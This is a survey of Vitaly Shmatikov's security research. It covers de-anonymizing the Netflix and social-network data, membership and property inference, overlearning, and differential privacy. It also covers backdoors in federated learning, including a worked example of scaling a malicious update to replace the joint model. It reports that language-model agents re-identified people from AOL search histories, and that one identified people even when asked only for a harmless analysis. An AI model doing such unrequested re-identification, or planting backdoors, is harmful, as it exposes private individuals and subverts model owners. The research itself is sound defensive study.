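# Vitaly Shmatikov on privacy attacks, backdoors and the security of machine learning models

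## Shmatikov's career and his early work on anonymous data

Vitaly Shmatikov is a professor of computer security at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. He studies how information leaks from systems whose operators believe they have protected it. His early work dealt with databases that companies had stripped of names before sharing them. In the mid-2010s he turned to machine learning, in which a program (the model) learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. He and his co-authors are best known there for their work on membership inference, determining whether a given record was in a model's training data, and on backdoors, hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. Throughout, he has argued that a model's accuracy on its assigned task does not show what else the model has learned.

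Shmatikov received his doctorate in computer science from Stanford University in 2000 under John Mitchell, with a thesis on checking security protocols by searching through the states they can reach. He then worked at SRI International, a research institute in California, joined the faculty of the University of Texas at Austin, and later moved to Cornell Tech. According to his SecureComm conference biography, his group had found more than 200 high-impact security and privacy flaws while he was still in Texas. He has repeatedly written papers with four younger researchers. Arvind Narayanan, his doctoral student in Texas, is now a computer scientist at Princeton. Reza Shokri went on to the National University of Singapore, Congzheng Song to Apple, and Eugene Bagdasaryan, who now spells his name Bagdasarian, to the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

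### The Netflix Prize records

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. Each record listed films, star ratings from one to five, and dates, with a number in place of the subscriber's name. Netflix told customers that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves in the data, because the company had released only a sample and had altered some of it.

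Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that this was wrong. They started from the fact that such data are sparse. In a table with a row for each subscriber and a column for each film, nearly every cell is empty, and the few filled cells differ greatly from person to person. For most subscribers, no other record was even half similar, counting only which films people had rated and ignoring stars and dates. The researchers also asked some acquaintances for their real rating histories and found two of these in the release. Netflix had changed at most 1 of 306 ratings in one record and at most 5 of 229 in the other.

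Their threat model (a statement of what an attacker can see and control, and what the attacker wants) requires the attacker to know very little. The attacker has the published table and knows a handful of films that one person has watched, roughly how much the person liked them and roughly when. Some of this may be wrong, and the attacker could learn it by chatting with a colleague at the water cooler. The attacker wants the rest of that person's record.

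The attack gives every record in the table a score. Each film the attacker knows about adds more to the score the more closely the record's rating and date match what the attacker believes. Rare films count for more, because almost everyone has seen the blockbusters and knowing that someone watched one narrows the search very little. Each film's weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

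Some record always gets the highest score, even if the person is not in the published sample. To check that the best match stands out, the attacker divides the gap between the two highest scores by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure the researchers named eccentricity. If the eccentricity is below 1.5, the algorithm reports no match. To test this, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the attack on a record, deleted the record and ran the attack again. With high probability, the algorithm found the record when it was there and reported no match when it was gone.

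A short calculation shows why the attacker needs to know so little. Suppose that a wrong record agrees with the target on a randomly chosen film with probability below 1 − δ. It then agrees on all of *m* films with probability at most (1 − δ)^*m*, and the chance that any of *N* wrong records does so is at most *N*(1 − δ)^*m*. The number of films needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. If δ is one half, the attacker needs one more film each time the database doubles in size.

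Real records were very easy to tell apart. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, the attack singled out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker still lacked about 3 bits of information, roughly a choice among eight equally likely candidates, down from 19 bits at the outset. Dates helped but were not necessary. Without them, 84% of subscribers could be identified from eight films, six of them correct, if the films were outside the 500 most rated. This condition is easy to meet, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten such films.

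In these experiments the researchers simulated the attacker's knowledge by sampling it from the records themselves and adding errors. The percentages therefore measure how identifiable a record is to someone who already has such knowledge, not how many people have it. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried the attack with real outside information, using the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). The sample was small because the site's terms restricted automated collection. Two of those users matched Netflix records with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored no more than 2. One of the matched records contained strong opinions on political and religious films that the user had not rated publicly.

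The two matches are very unlikely to be accidents, and they show that an attacker can use someone's public ratings to find their private ones. But nobody confirmed the matches with the people concerned, and the sample is no basis for estimating how many IMDb users could be found this way. The researchers called the work a proof of concept.

### Friendships, identifiers and the cost of anonymity

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) showed in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* that a list of friends can identify someone, just as a list of films can. Their algorithm matches accounts across two networks using only the pattern of connections. The attacker first finds a few "seeds", people whose accounts in both networks are already known. The algorithm then looks for pairs of accounts whose neighbours it has already matched, accepts the pairs that fit clearly better than the alternatives, and repeats,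 so that each match makes further ones easier. Starting from 150 seeds, the researchers used the contact network of the photo site Flickr to identify accounts in a Twitter network without names. They checked the result against about 27,000 people whose usernames or real names had linked their two accounts. In a count that gave well-connected accounts more weight, the algorithm identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and gave no answer for 57%. The abstract reports a 12% error rate, but about 28% of the answers the algorithm did give were wrong. In 41% of the errors, it chose a direct neighbour of the right account.

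By 2010 the two had turned these results into an argument about law and business practice. Companies promise to remove "personally identifiable information", and the main American health-privacy rule lists 18 identifiers that a hospital can remove to treat records as de-identified. A fixed list makes sense in laws against identity theft, which cover data like bank account and Social Security numbers. It fails as a test of anonymity because, as Narayanan and Shmatikov had already written, any element "can be identifying in combination with others". For example, a long enough list of books identifies its reader even though no single book on it does. Re-identification only requires facts that are fairly stable over time and numerous enough that no two people share them all. On this view, "personally identifiable information" has no technical meaning, and a data holder has to consider what someone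 could do with the data as a whole.

Data publishers could protect people more carefully than by just deleting names. Under k-anonymity, they coarsen attributes such as postcode, age and sex until every combination that occurs is shared by at least *k* records. In *The Cost of Privacy*, Brickell and Shmatikov (2008) compared this with the cruder method of deleting either those attributes or the sensitive column. In one test on 45,222 census records, an attacker knew people's age, sex and race and wanted their occupation. With those three attributes deleted, the attacker's best guess was right 13.3% of the time. The unaltered table raised that by 10.3 percentage points. The gain was still 9.6 points with *k* set to 10, and 8.9 with *k* set to 1,000. A legitimate researcher could predict marital status with 69.5% accuracy from the full table and 69.3% with the occupation column deleted, so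 k-anonymity could preserve hardly any usefulness that deletion would lose. Brickell and Shmatikov concluded that even a little privacy requires destroying nearly all of the data's usefulness.

Li and Li (2009), in *On the Tradeoff Between Privacy and Utility in Data Publishing*, objected that the setup of the comparison determined its result. The researcher in these tests knows extra columns that the attacker does not, so the researcher starts with better predictions and has less to gain from any release. They added that it is a mistake to weigh privacy directly against usefulness, because privacy has to hold for each individual while usefulness adds up over a population. This is a good objection to the general verdict, but it does not change the attacker's figures, which show that k-anonymity was little better than doing nothing on this dataset.

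### The need for outside data

All these attacks rely on outside data that overlap with the anonymous records, a point that defenders of anonymization have emphasized. In a 2014 report, Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro calculated that the Netflix researchers had re-identified two people out of 480,189. Narayanan and Felten (2014) answered in *No silver bullet* that this was like dismissing a demonstration that a car's security system can be hacked because only one car had been broken into. ITIF (2014), an American technology-policy institute, replied that researchers often share de-identified survey data and that there was no evidence of routine re-identification. That may be true, but someone who re-identifies a neighbour for private reasons is unlikely to disclose it.

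Narayanan and Felten conceded part of the point. The organizers of a contest to predict patients' future health had asked Narayanan to attack their de-identified insurance claims, and he found no large public source of medical information to match them against. Estimates of the risk depend mostly on assumptions about what the attacker knows. The official estimate of the chance of re-identifying a patient was 0.84%, but Narayanan got up to 12.5% by assuming that an attacker knew the year of each medical visit.

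Language-model agents that can run code and search the web have since changed what an attacker can find out. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with agents given only general instructions in plain English. From two noisy ratings, an agent running GPT-5 picked the right person 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the 2008 method. The older method reached 60.2% when its date tolerance matched the 21-day noise in the test, which is probably the fairer comparison. Claude 4.5 reached only 53.3%, with wide variation between runs. The pool held 1,000 people instead of 480,189, and the experimenters gave the agent the outside data. The result shows that an attacker no longer needs to design an algorithm, but the experiment did not test how an attacker would get the outside data.

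Ko and colleagues also tested an agent on search histories that AOL had released without names in 2006. They removed histories in which users had plainly identified themselves, chose 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests recurred, and gave the agent these histories and web access but no other material. For ten of them, the agent gave a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers had picked promising cases, so this one-in-four rate cannot be generalized to all search histories, and public evidence is weaker than confirmation from the person. Still, the agent found its own outside data, starting from searches that were almost twenty years old. In a separate set of constructed cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20, even though the request was for a harmless analysis and did not mention identification.

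The objection still applies to records with no public counterpart, which may include many medical ones. It is much less reassuring in general, because part of the protection was the work of searching, which now takes little effort. A data holder also cannot know what will be public in ten years, and cannot recall a dataset once others have copied it. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) looked back at the Netflix work in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* and concluded that whoever releases data should have to show that nobody can link the data to individuals.

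### Blurred faces and the move to machine learning

In the Netflix attack, people chose to compare films, star ratings and dates. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) instead used a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple adjustable functions, to select what to compare. Newspapers and video sites hide faces by blurring them or by pixelation, which replaces each square of the picture with its average colour. The researchers obscured clear photographs of known people in the same way and trained a network to name the person from the obscured version.

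On photographs of 530 celebrities, pixelated in squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the network's top guess was right 57% of the time, compared with 0.19% by chance, and the right name was among its top five guesses 72% of the time. It also reached 57% against YouTube's face blurring in a smaller test with 40 people. The attacker also needs outside data, in this case clear photographs of everyone who might be in the picture, so the method cannot identify a complete stranger. McPherson and colleagues did not have to work out what information survived the blurring, because the network learned to use it during training. A network trained for a harmless purpose may likewise learn information that its makers did not intend it to learn.

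### Basic terms

Training accuracy is the share of its training examples that a model answers correctly. Test accuracy is the share it answers correctly among examples kept out of training. In the experiment with 40 people, McPherson and colleagues trained on eight photographs of each person and tested on the other two. A model is overfitting when it performs better on its training data than on new data of the same kind.

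An attacker with **black-box access** can only send a model inputs and look at its outputs, as a customer of an online service does. An attacker with **white-box access** can see the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The same terms apply to other software. The attack on YouTube's blurring needed only black-box access, since anyone could upload a video and get the blurred version back.

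In federated learning, many participants train one joint model from data they keep to themselves. In each round, a server sends out the current model, participants adjust it using their own data, and the server averages their changes into a new version. A phone company can improve a keyboard's word suggestions this way without collecting what people type, although the phones still send it updates computed from that text.

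Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a computation's output. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that differ in one person's record. A randomized computation *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs, Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]. The usual method is to add random noise. Unlike removing names, this gives a guarantee that holds whatever outside data the attacker has, but the guarantee's strength depends on ε (epsilon). At ε = 1, which Narayanan and Shmatikov give as the value usually considered acceptable, one person's record can change an outcome's probability by a factor of at most 2.7. They point out that Apple's version turned out to allow an ε of 16 per day, a factor of almost nine million, and call this "differential privacy theater".

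## What a trained model reveals about its training data

A model's answers can be enough to tell whose records a company used to train it, even if the company keeps both the dataset and the model private. Releasing a model or its answers looks safer than publishing records without names because a model consists of parameters rather than people's film ratings.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines membership inference as determining only whether a model trained on a record that the attacker already has in full. The answer can do harm even though the attacker learns nothing new about the record's contents. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was used reveals that person's diagnosis.

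Membership inference differs from model inversion, which uses a model's outputs to infer features of a hidden input or of a typical member of a class. Inverting an image classifier's "truck" class gives at best a vague average of trucks, not a photograph from the training set. Membership inference also differs from inference about a whole population. If a medical model shows that a visible trait is correlated with a genetic disease, anyone can use that correlation to guess whether a stranger who was never in the study has the disease. Nobody can prevent this without making the model useless. Shokri and colleagues therefore asked only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

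### Shadow training

A classifier typically returns a probability for each possible class, and these probabilities often look different for records it was trained on. The attacker wants to recognise the difference but has no confirmed members to learn from. Shokri and colleagues solved this by building imitations of the target, called shadow models:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models on them, using the same algorithm or the same online service as the target's owner.
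2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and labels the outputs "in", then queries it with an equal number of other records and labels those outputs "out".
3. The attacker trains an attack classifier to predict "in" or "out" from a record's true class and the probabilities that the shadow model returned.
4. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target model and gives the resulting probabilities to the attack classifier.

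An attacker who has no records similar to the training data can generate some. The attacker starts from a random record, changes a few features at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the target model's confidence. In one test, this took an average of 156 queries per synthetic record.

The researchers tried the attack on models built by Google's online training service. In the main test, each record listed which of 600 products a shopper had bought, and the model sorted shoppers into between 2 and 100 purchasing styles. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that are members. Half the test records were members, so guessing gives a precision of 0.5.

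| Data (number of classes) | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases (2) | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.505 |
| Purchases (10) | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.550 |
| Purchases (20) | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.590 |
| Purchases (50) | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.860 |
| Purchases (100) | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.935 |
| Texas hospital stays (100) | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.657 |
| Adult census records (2) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.503 |
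| MNIST handwritten digits (10) | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.517 |

The attack works best when training accuracy is far above test accuracy, so overfitting clearly matters. More classes also give the attacker more numbers to examine, and a model must make finer distinctions to tell apart 100 shopping styles than two. The purchase results don't show how much each factor contributes, because the accuracy gap grows with the number of classes.

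A comparison between services gives better evidence that overfitting is not the only cause of leakage. On the 100-class purchase data, the gap between training and test accuracy was 34 percentage points for Google's model and 47 and 50 points for two models from Amazon. Yet the attack's median precision was 0.94 against Google's model and only 0.74 and 0.84 against Amazon's. Shokri and colleagues concluded that a model's type and structure also affect how much it leaks. This is convincing if overfitting is measured by the accuracy gap, but accuracy counts only right and wrong answers. A model could also overfit by being more confident on its training data than on new data, which the gap would not show.

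Hiding the probabilities gave only limited protection. When a locally trained purchase model returned only its chosen label, the attack's overall accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. This was still well above chance, because the model mislabelled members and non-members differently. Regularization, which penalizes large parameters to discourage overfitting, worked better. One setting lowered the attack's accuracy to 77% while raising the model's own test accuracy from 66% to 72%. A stronger setting lowered the attack's accuracy to 53%, but left the model's test accuracy three points below the original 66%.

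### Base rates and the way researchers judge attacks now

The precision of 0.935 depends on half the candidates being members. Recall, the share of members that the attack finds, was 0.994 in the same test. These figures imply that the attack also flagged about 6.9% of non-members. At those rates, if an attacker checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 are members, the attack flags about 99 members and 684 non-members, so its precision is about 13%. The attack is therefore poor at searching a large population where few people are members, though an attacker who already has good reason to suspect that a particular person is a member can do better.

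An attacker could instead flag only the people with the most extreme scores as members. Researchers therefore now report the share of members an attack catches when it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of non-members. They also report the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC summarizes the whole ranking, so an attack with a respectable AUC can still catch very few members when it is limited to a low rate of false positives.

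Near-duplicates cause a different kind of error. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. An attack may correctly show that a model has memorized something about a small group of similar records without showing which record it came from. This matters a great deal if the result is used as evidence in court.

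### Language models and proof of use

People might want evidence that a company has used their data without permission, and Song and Shmatikov adapted membership inference to provide it in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (2018). Their method tests whether a model was trained on a particular user's texts. The auditor records how high the model ranked each word in those texts among its predictions, then counts how often each range of ranks occurs. A classifier trained on shadow models uses these counts to predict whether the user's texts were in the training data. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) explains that the method exploits the tendency of text models to memorize rare words. According to the survey *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), it needs very few queries.

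Modern language models train on far more text than those small models did and often see most of it only once, which leaves a much weaker trace of each document. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether earlier attacks had failed because they used too little compute. They trained over 4,000 reference models (the equivalent of shadow models), each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The attacks beat chance, but in realistic training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

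Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, compared 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Average scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and levelled off at 32 billion. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. Many earlier benchmarks were mismatched because they used old texts as members and texts written after training as non-members. An attack could score well on them just by telling old text from new.

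*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment. The researchers repeated an official training stage of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using 7,814 pairs of similar documents. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. They could then compare the new model with the developer's own, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the substitutions. No real attacker has such a good reference model. For previously unseen documents inserted once, the main attack reached an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of the documents used in training at a 1% false-positive rate. If 1% of candidate documents had been used in training, fewer than 4% of those the attack flagged would be correct matches. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source identified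 31.4%, though the researchers added that analysis after setting their original plan.

Training data is easier to detect when a document is repeated or when many documents are tested together. Banaei and colleagues could detect most papers that appeared between four and eight times. A single document gave weak evidence, but 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This suggests that Song and Shmatikov were right to audit a user's texts together instead of one at a time. It also means that the low detection rates offer little reassurance to writers whose work appears in many places online.

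Detecting in an experiment that a model was trained on a text is easier than proving it in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that an accuser has to show how rarely the test would flag a model that was not trained on the disputed text. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved without the text, but outsiders do not know the rest of the training data and cannot afford to retrain the model. Comparing a published article with an unpublished draft does not solve this, because the model may have learned from other people's quotations or discussions of the article.

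Zhang and colleagues propose preparing for the test before publication. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it, then later rank all one billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the number, the chance that it lands in the top *k* is at most *k* divided by a billion, or one in a million for the top thousand, whatever else was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks in the text and the extraction of long passages from the model as sound evidence. For an ordinary text that the model does not reproduce, membership inference can support a suspicion that the model trained on it but cannot prove it.

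### What shared updates reveal

Besides membership, an attacker can infer properties of the training data that have nothing to do with the model's task, such as whether the people in a set of photographs wear glasses. This is called property inference. Shmatikov found this problem in a type of system that he and Shokri had proposed in 2015, in which organizations train a model together by sharing updates to its parameters instead of their data. Each participant could share only a fraction of its updates and add noise for differential privacy.

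*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018), which Shmatikov co-authored, showed that a curious participant could learn about other participants' data from the model updates shared during training. A text model stores a separate list of numbers for each word, and a training step changes only the lists for words in the current batch, so the changes reveal which words another participant used. Updates to a location model reveal places in the same way. With batches of 100 location records, the researchers identified the records that were in the batch with 99% precision and missed none. With batches of 2,000, precision fell to 62% because so many places appeared in every batch.

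To infer other properties, the attacker needs some labelled examples, such as photographs of people with and without glasses. The attacker computes the updates that each kind of photograph would produce and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker then subtracts their own contribution from the change in the joint model to get the other participants' combined update, and classifies it. In a two-party test, the joint model learned to recognise gender, and the attack detected batches of photographs of Black people with an AUC of 1.0, even though race and gender were almost uncorrelated in the data. In another test, the attack detected when photographs of a particular person entered the training data.

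The attack got weaker with more participants. On two face tasks, the AUC was around 0.8 with 12 participants and declined beyond that. With 30 participants, the attack could still identify some reviewers by their writing. When the server shared only averaged models, as in federated learning, the attack detected two faces but failed on two others. These results are much better evidence about a few hospitals training together than about millions of phones.

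The obvious defences worked poorly. Sharing only 10% of the updates still left an AUC of 0.84 for inferring where reviewers came from, down from 0.93. Restricting the location model to the 1,000 most popular places stopped membership inference, but it reduced the model's accuracy on its own task to chance. Melis and colleagues also noted that the 2015 design needed extremely large values of ε to train an accurate model, so its differential privacy offered little protection.

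### What else has the model learned?

A model can also learn to recognise attributes that are not part of its training objective. Song and Shmatikov (2019) called this "overlearning" in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They considered services that split a model between a phone and a server. The phone runs the early layers and sends the result, a list of numbers called a representation, to the server, which runs the rest. The split is supposed to protect the original photograph or text.

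The attacker sees a representation and tries to infer a sensitive attribute of the input. The researchers gave the attacker a separate set of labelled examples, ran these through the phone's part of the model, and trained a second network to predict the attribute from the resulting representations. They also tried two ways of censoring the attribute. Adversarial training penalizes the model when a rival network can predict the attribute. The information-theoretic method penalizes the model based on an estimate of how much information the representation carries about the attribute.

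| Assigned task (accuracy without censoring) | Attribute the attacker infers | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial censoring | Information-theoretic censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face (90.4%) | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Gender from a face (98.8%) | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene (91.4%) | Which of 365 scene types | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
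| Age of a tweet's author (76.2%) | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | not reported |

Even when gender classifiers were trained on faces of a single race, the attacker could use their representations to infer which of four racial groups a person belonged to. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as for the model trained on all four groups. Part of the explanation may be that a photograph shows a person's race and the network fails to discard that information. But the researchers also found that the trained models were useful starting points for new tasks. Adapting the gender classifier to identify people, with a small set of new examples, gave accuracy 7 to 15 percentage points higher than training from scratch on the same examples. Medical records showed no consistent gain, so the effect varies with the data.

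Censoring fails for several reasons. Someone has to list the unwanted attributes in advance, and the training data must contain examples of them, so a race absent from the data can't be censored. An attacker can also partly undo censoring. Song and Shmatikov trained a network to convert adversarially censored representations into uncensored ones, which raised the accuracy of inferring race from 53.3% to 59.4%. Censoring one layer also leaves the others available for new tasks. Strongly censoring the first layer prevented this but reduced the gender classifier's accuracy by 45 percentage points.

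The researchers concluded that censoring cannot suppress this information, but in their own results on the scene data, the information-theoretic method removed nearly all the leakage from the final layer and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Censoring can work for a known attribute at a known point in a model, but it gives no assurance about attributes that nobody thought to list.

This result changed what Shmatikov could reasonably ask for. In *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, a 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he had argued that developers should ask not only whether a model has learned its task but "what else has the model learned?" A model's unused capacity can hold unrelated features, or even training data that malicious code has made it memorize, without any loss of test accuracy. He called for "least-privilege" models that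 learn only what their task requires, named after the security principle that a component gets only the information and powers it needs. In a short paper with the same title, Shmatikov and Song suggested that methods for removing bias, such as adversarial censoring, might help.

A year later they had tested that method and found it inadequate. "We can't really constrain what the model is learning," Shmatikov told security researchers at University College London in 2019, only how it is used. The journalist Wendy M. Grossman reported the talk in her column *Runaway*, reposted on downes.ca. Least privilege remains a sensible aim, but on this evidence it has to apply to the system around the model: who can query it, what it returns, and what others may do with the output. Song and Shmatikov gave regulators similar advice. Under European data-protection law, companies must state the purposes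 for which they collect data, but a company cannot list everything a model will learn from that data.

### Differential privacy and unlearning

Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the model, which directly limits membership inference. The usual training method computes a gradient for each example, which is the direction and size of the change that example would make to the model's parameters. It then clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length, and adds random noise to the total for each batch. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) found that the resulting loss of accuracy falls mostly on small groups.

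"Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" demonstrates its claim most clearly with handwritten digits. The experiment used only 500 training examples of the digit 8, against about 6,000 of each other digit. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With it, at an ε of about 6.2, the model recognised 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Differentially private training clips each example's gradient to a maximum size and adds random noise. Either step alone left accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the drop came from combining them. A model initially fits rare examples badly, so they produce large gradients. Clipping shrinks these gradients, and the noise then obscures them. A random batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, too few to average the noise away.

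The researchers found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for tweets in African-American English. Group size was not the only factor, since a model that classified animal photographs still did well on reptiles, a relatively rare class. Larger batches narrowed the gap for digits but weakened the privacy guarantee. Some of this tension is probably unavoidable, because a model allowed to learn very little from any one person will have trouble learning about a small group.

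Differential privacy for single records does not stop property inference, because a property such as authorship can hold for hundreds of records. Applying it to everything a participant contributes would cover that case, but when Melis and colleagues tried this for a gender classifier with up to 30 participants, the model failed to learn. They expected such protection to need at least thousands of participants.

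Machine unlearning tries to address leaks by removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which has more than thirty authors including Shmatikov, distinguishes removal from suppression. Removal means that the data no longer influence the model's parameters. The straightforward method is to retrain the model without the data, which is often prohibitively expensive for large models. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely, for example with a filter, but the information may remain in the parameters. A company that filters someone's name out of a chatbot's answers may therefore not have complied with a legal order to delete that person's data.

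Removing a person's data also does not guarantee that a model will stop revealing information about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. A user enters the person's address and other public details, and the model correctly infers a health condition. A membership test should find no trace of the person's data, because the retraining removed it. The model is instead drawing on patterns in the population, a kind of inference that Shokri and colleagues had set aside because no useful model can avoid it. Overlearned abilities are equally hard to delete, since a model does not learn to recognise faces from any one photograph.

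## Hidden behaviour planted during training

Overlearning happens by accident, but an attacker who can influence training can also teach a model extra behaviour on purpose. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier that recognised most cars correctly but labelled cars with racing stripes as birds. Such a model does the attacker's task when the trigger is present and the owner's task otherwise. Ordinary test data contain few triggers or none, so the backdoor barely changes test accuracy.

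A backdoor attacker creates a mistake in a model during training. By contrast, an adversarial example is an input altered to exploit a mistake that an unmodified model already makes, such as a photograph of a car with a few pixels changed so that the classifier answers "bird". Data poisoning, which means altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves, is one way to plant a backdoor. Traditional poisoning, however, makes the model worse on a large share of inputs, and an owner would soon notice a classifier that had become bad at cars in general.

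A backdoor gives an attacker very little if its trigger is a pattern of pixels that the attacker must add to each picture, because the attacker has to tamper with both the training and the picture, while an adversarial example requires changing only the picture. Racing stripes occur on real cars, so they can trigger a backdoor without any change to the picture. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this a semantic backdoor and gave the example of a car's camera that takes a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Every car running the model would make the mistake with no further effort from the attacker, who would otherwise have to alter hundreds of billboards.

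In his work on backdoors, Shmatikov treats a model as untrusted software from a long supply chain. The model's owner may combine updates from strangers, training code from a public library, text collected from the web and a model that someone else has trained. An attacker's options depend on which of these they control.

### A malicious participant

In federated learning, let *G* be the current joint model, *L*ᵢ the version that participant *i* submits, *n* the total number of participants and η the global learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each round. The server computes

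*G*(new) = *G* + (η/*n*) · Σ(*L*ᵢ − *G*),

where the sum covers the participants chosen for that round.

Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the joint model and 0.80 in the attacker's backdoored version, with 100 participants and a global learning rate of 1. If the attacker submits 0.80, the server adds a hundredth of the difference and the joint value rises only to 0.503. So the attacker multiplies the difference by 100 and submits 0.50 + 100 × 0.30 = 30.5. The server then adds a hundredth of the new difference, or 0.30, which brings the joint value to about 0.80. Honest participants also move it a little, but late in training their changes mostly cancel out. Bagdasaryan and colleagues called this model replacement, because the attacker's model replaces the joint one. It is a form of model poisoning, in which an attacker submits a manipulated model or update instead of manipulated data.

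The researchers tried three triggers in photographs of cars: green paint, racing stripes and a striped wall in the background. One attacker, chosen for one round, got almost 100% of the triggered test images labelled as birds without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded as honest participants kept training. The researchers tested each trigger on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so the success rate is weak evidence about how well the backdoor would work on new cars.

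A second experiment used a word predictor trained on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users. The attacker wanted a particular word to follow a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". With model replacement, eight malicious participants were enough to reach 50% accuracy on this hidden task. Poisoning only the training data required 400 malicious participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of all participants according to its results section, which would be about 2,000. By either figure, model replacement needed at least 50 times fewer attackers.

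The server could look for suspicious updates, but even honest updates leak information about the data behind them. To protect that data, federated systems can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the combined update, so it cannot tell who submitted what. Even where the server can inspect individual updates, an attacker who knows which checks it runs can train a model to pass them.

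Limiting the size of each update is a simpler defence. If the server in the example allows a change of at most 1, it cuts the attacker's change from 30 to 1, and the joint value moves only to 0.51. Reaching 0.80 would take 30 such rounds, and honest participants would pull the value back in between. In practice, the limit applies to the length of the whole update, not to each parameter. Bagdasaryan and colleagues combined such a limit with random noise and found that the attack still worked for some phrases when attackers made up 5% of the participants in a round. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the word predictor much less accurate.

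In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) disagreed about how much this defence harms the main task. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people and an attacker who wanted certain people's 7s read as 1s. With one attacker in every round of 30 participants, a suitable limit on the size of updates stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task. A looser limit also helped if the server added a little noise. Even without defences, the attack weakened once attackers made up less than 1% of participants. Under secure aggregation, however, participants would have to prove that their hidden updates respected the limit, and nobody yet had an efficient way to do this.

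Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*. They chose triggers that rarely appear in honest participants' data, such as Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labelled as trucks. With few honest examples to correct the mistake, the attacker could stay within the size limit and build up the backdoor over many rounds. The backdoor survived size limits, weak noise and several alternatives to plain averaging when attackers made up 0.5% to 1% of participants. It weakened when honest participants also had correctly labelled pictures of the planes.

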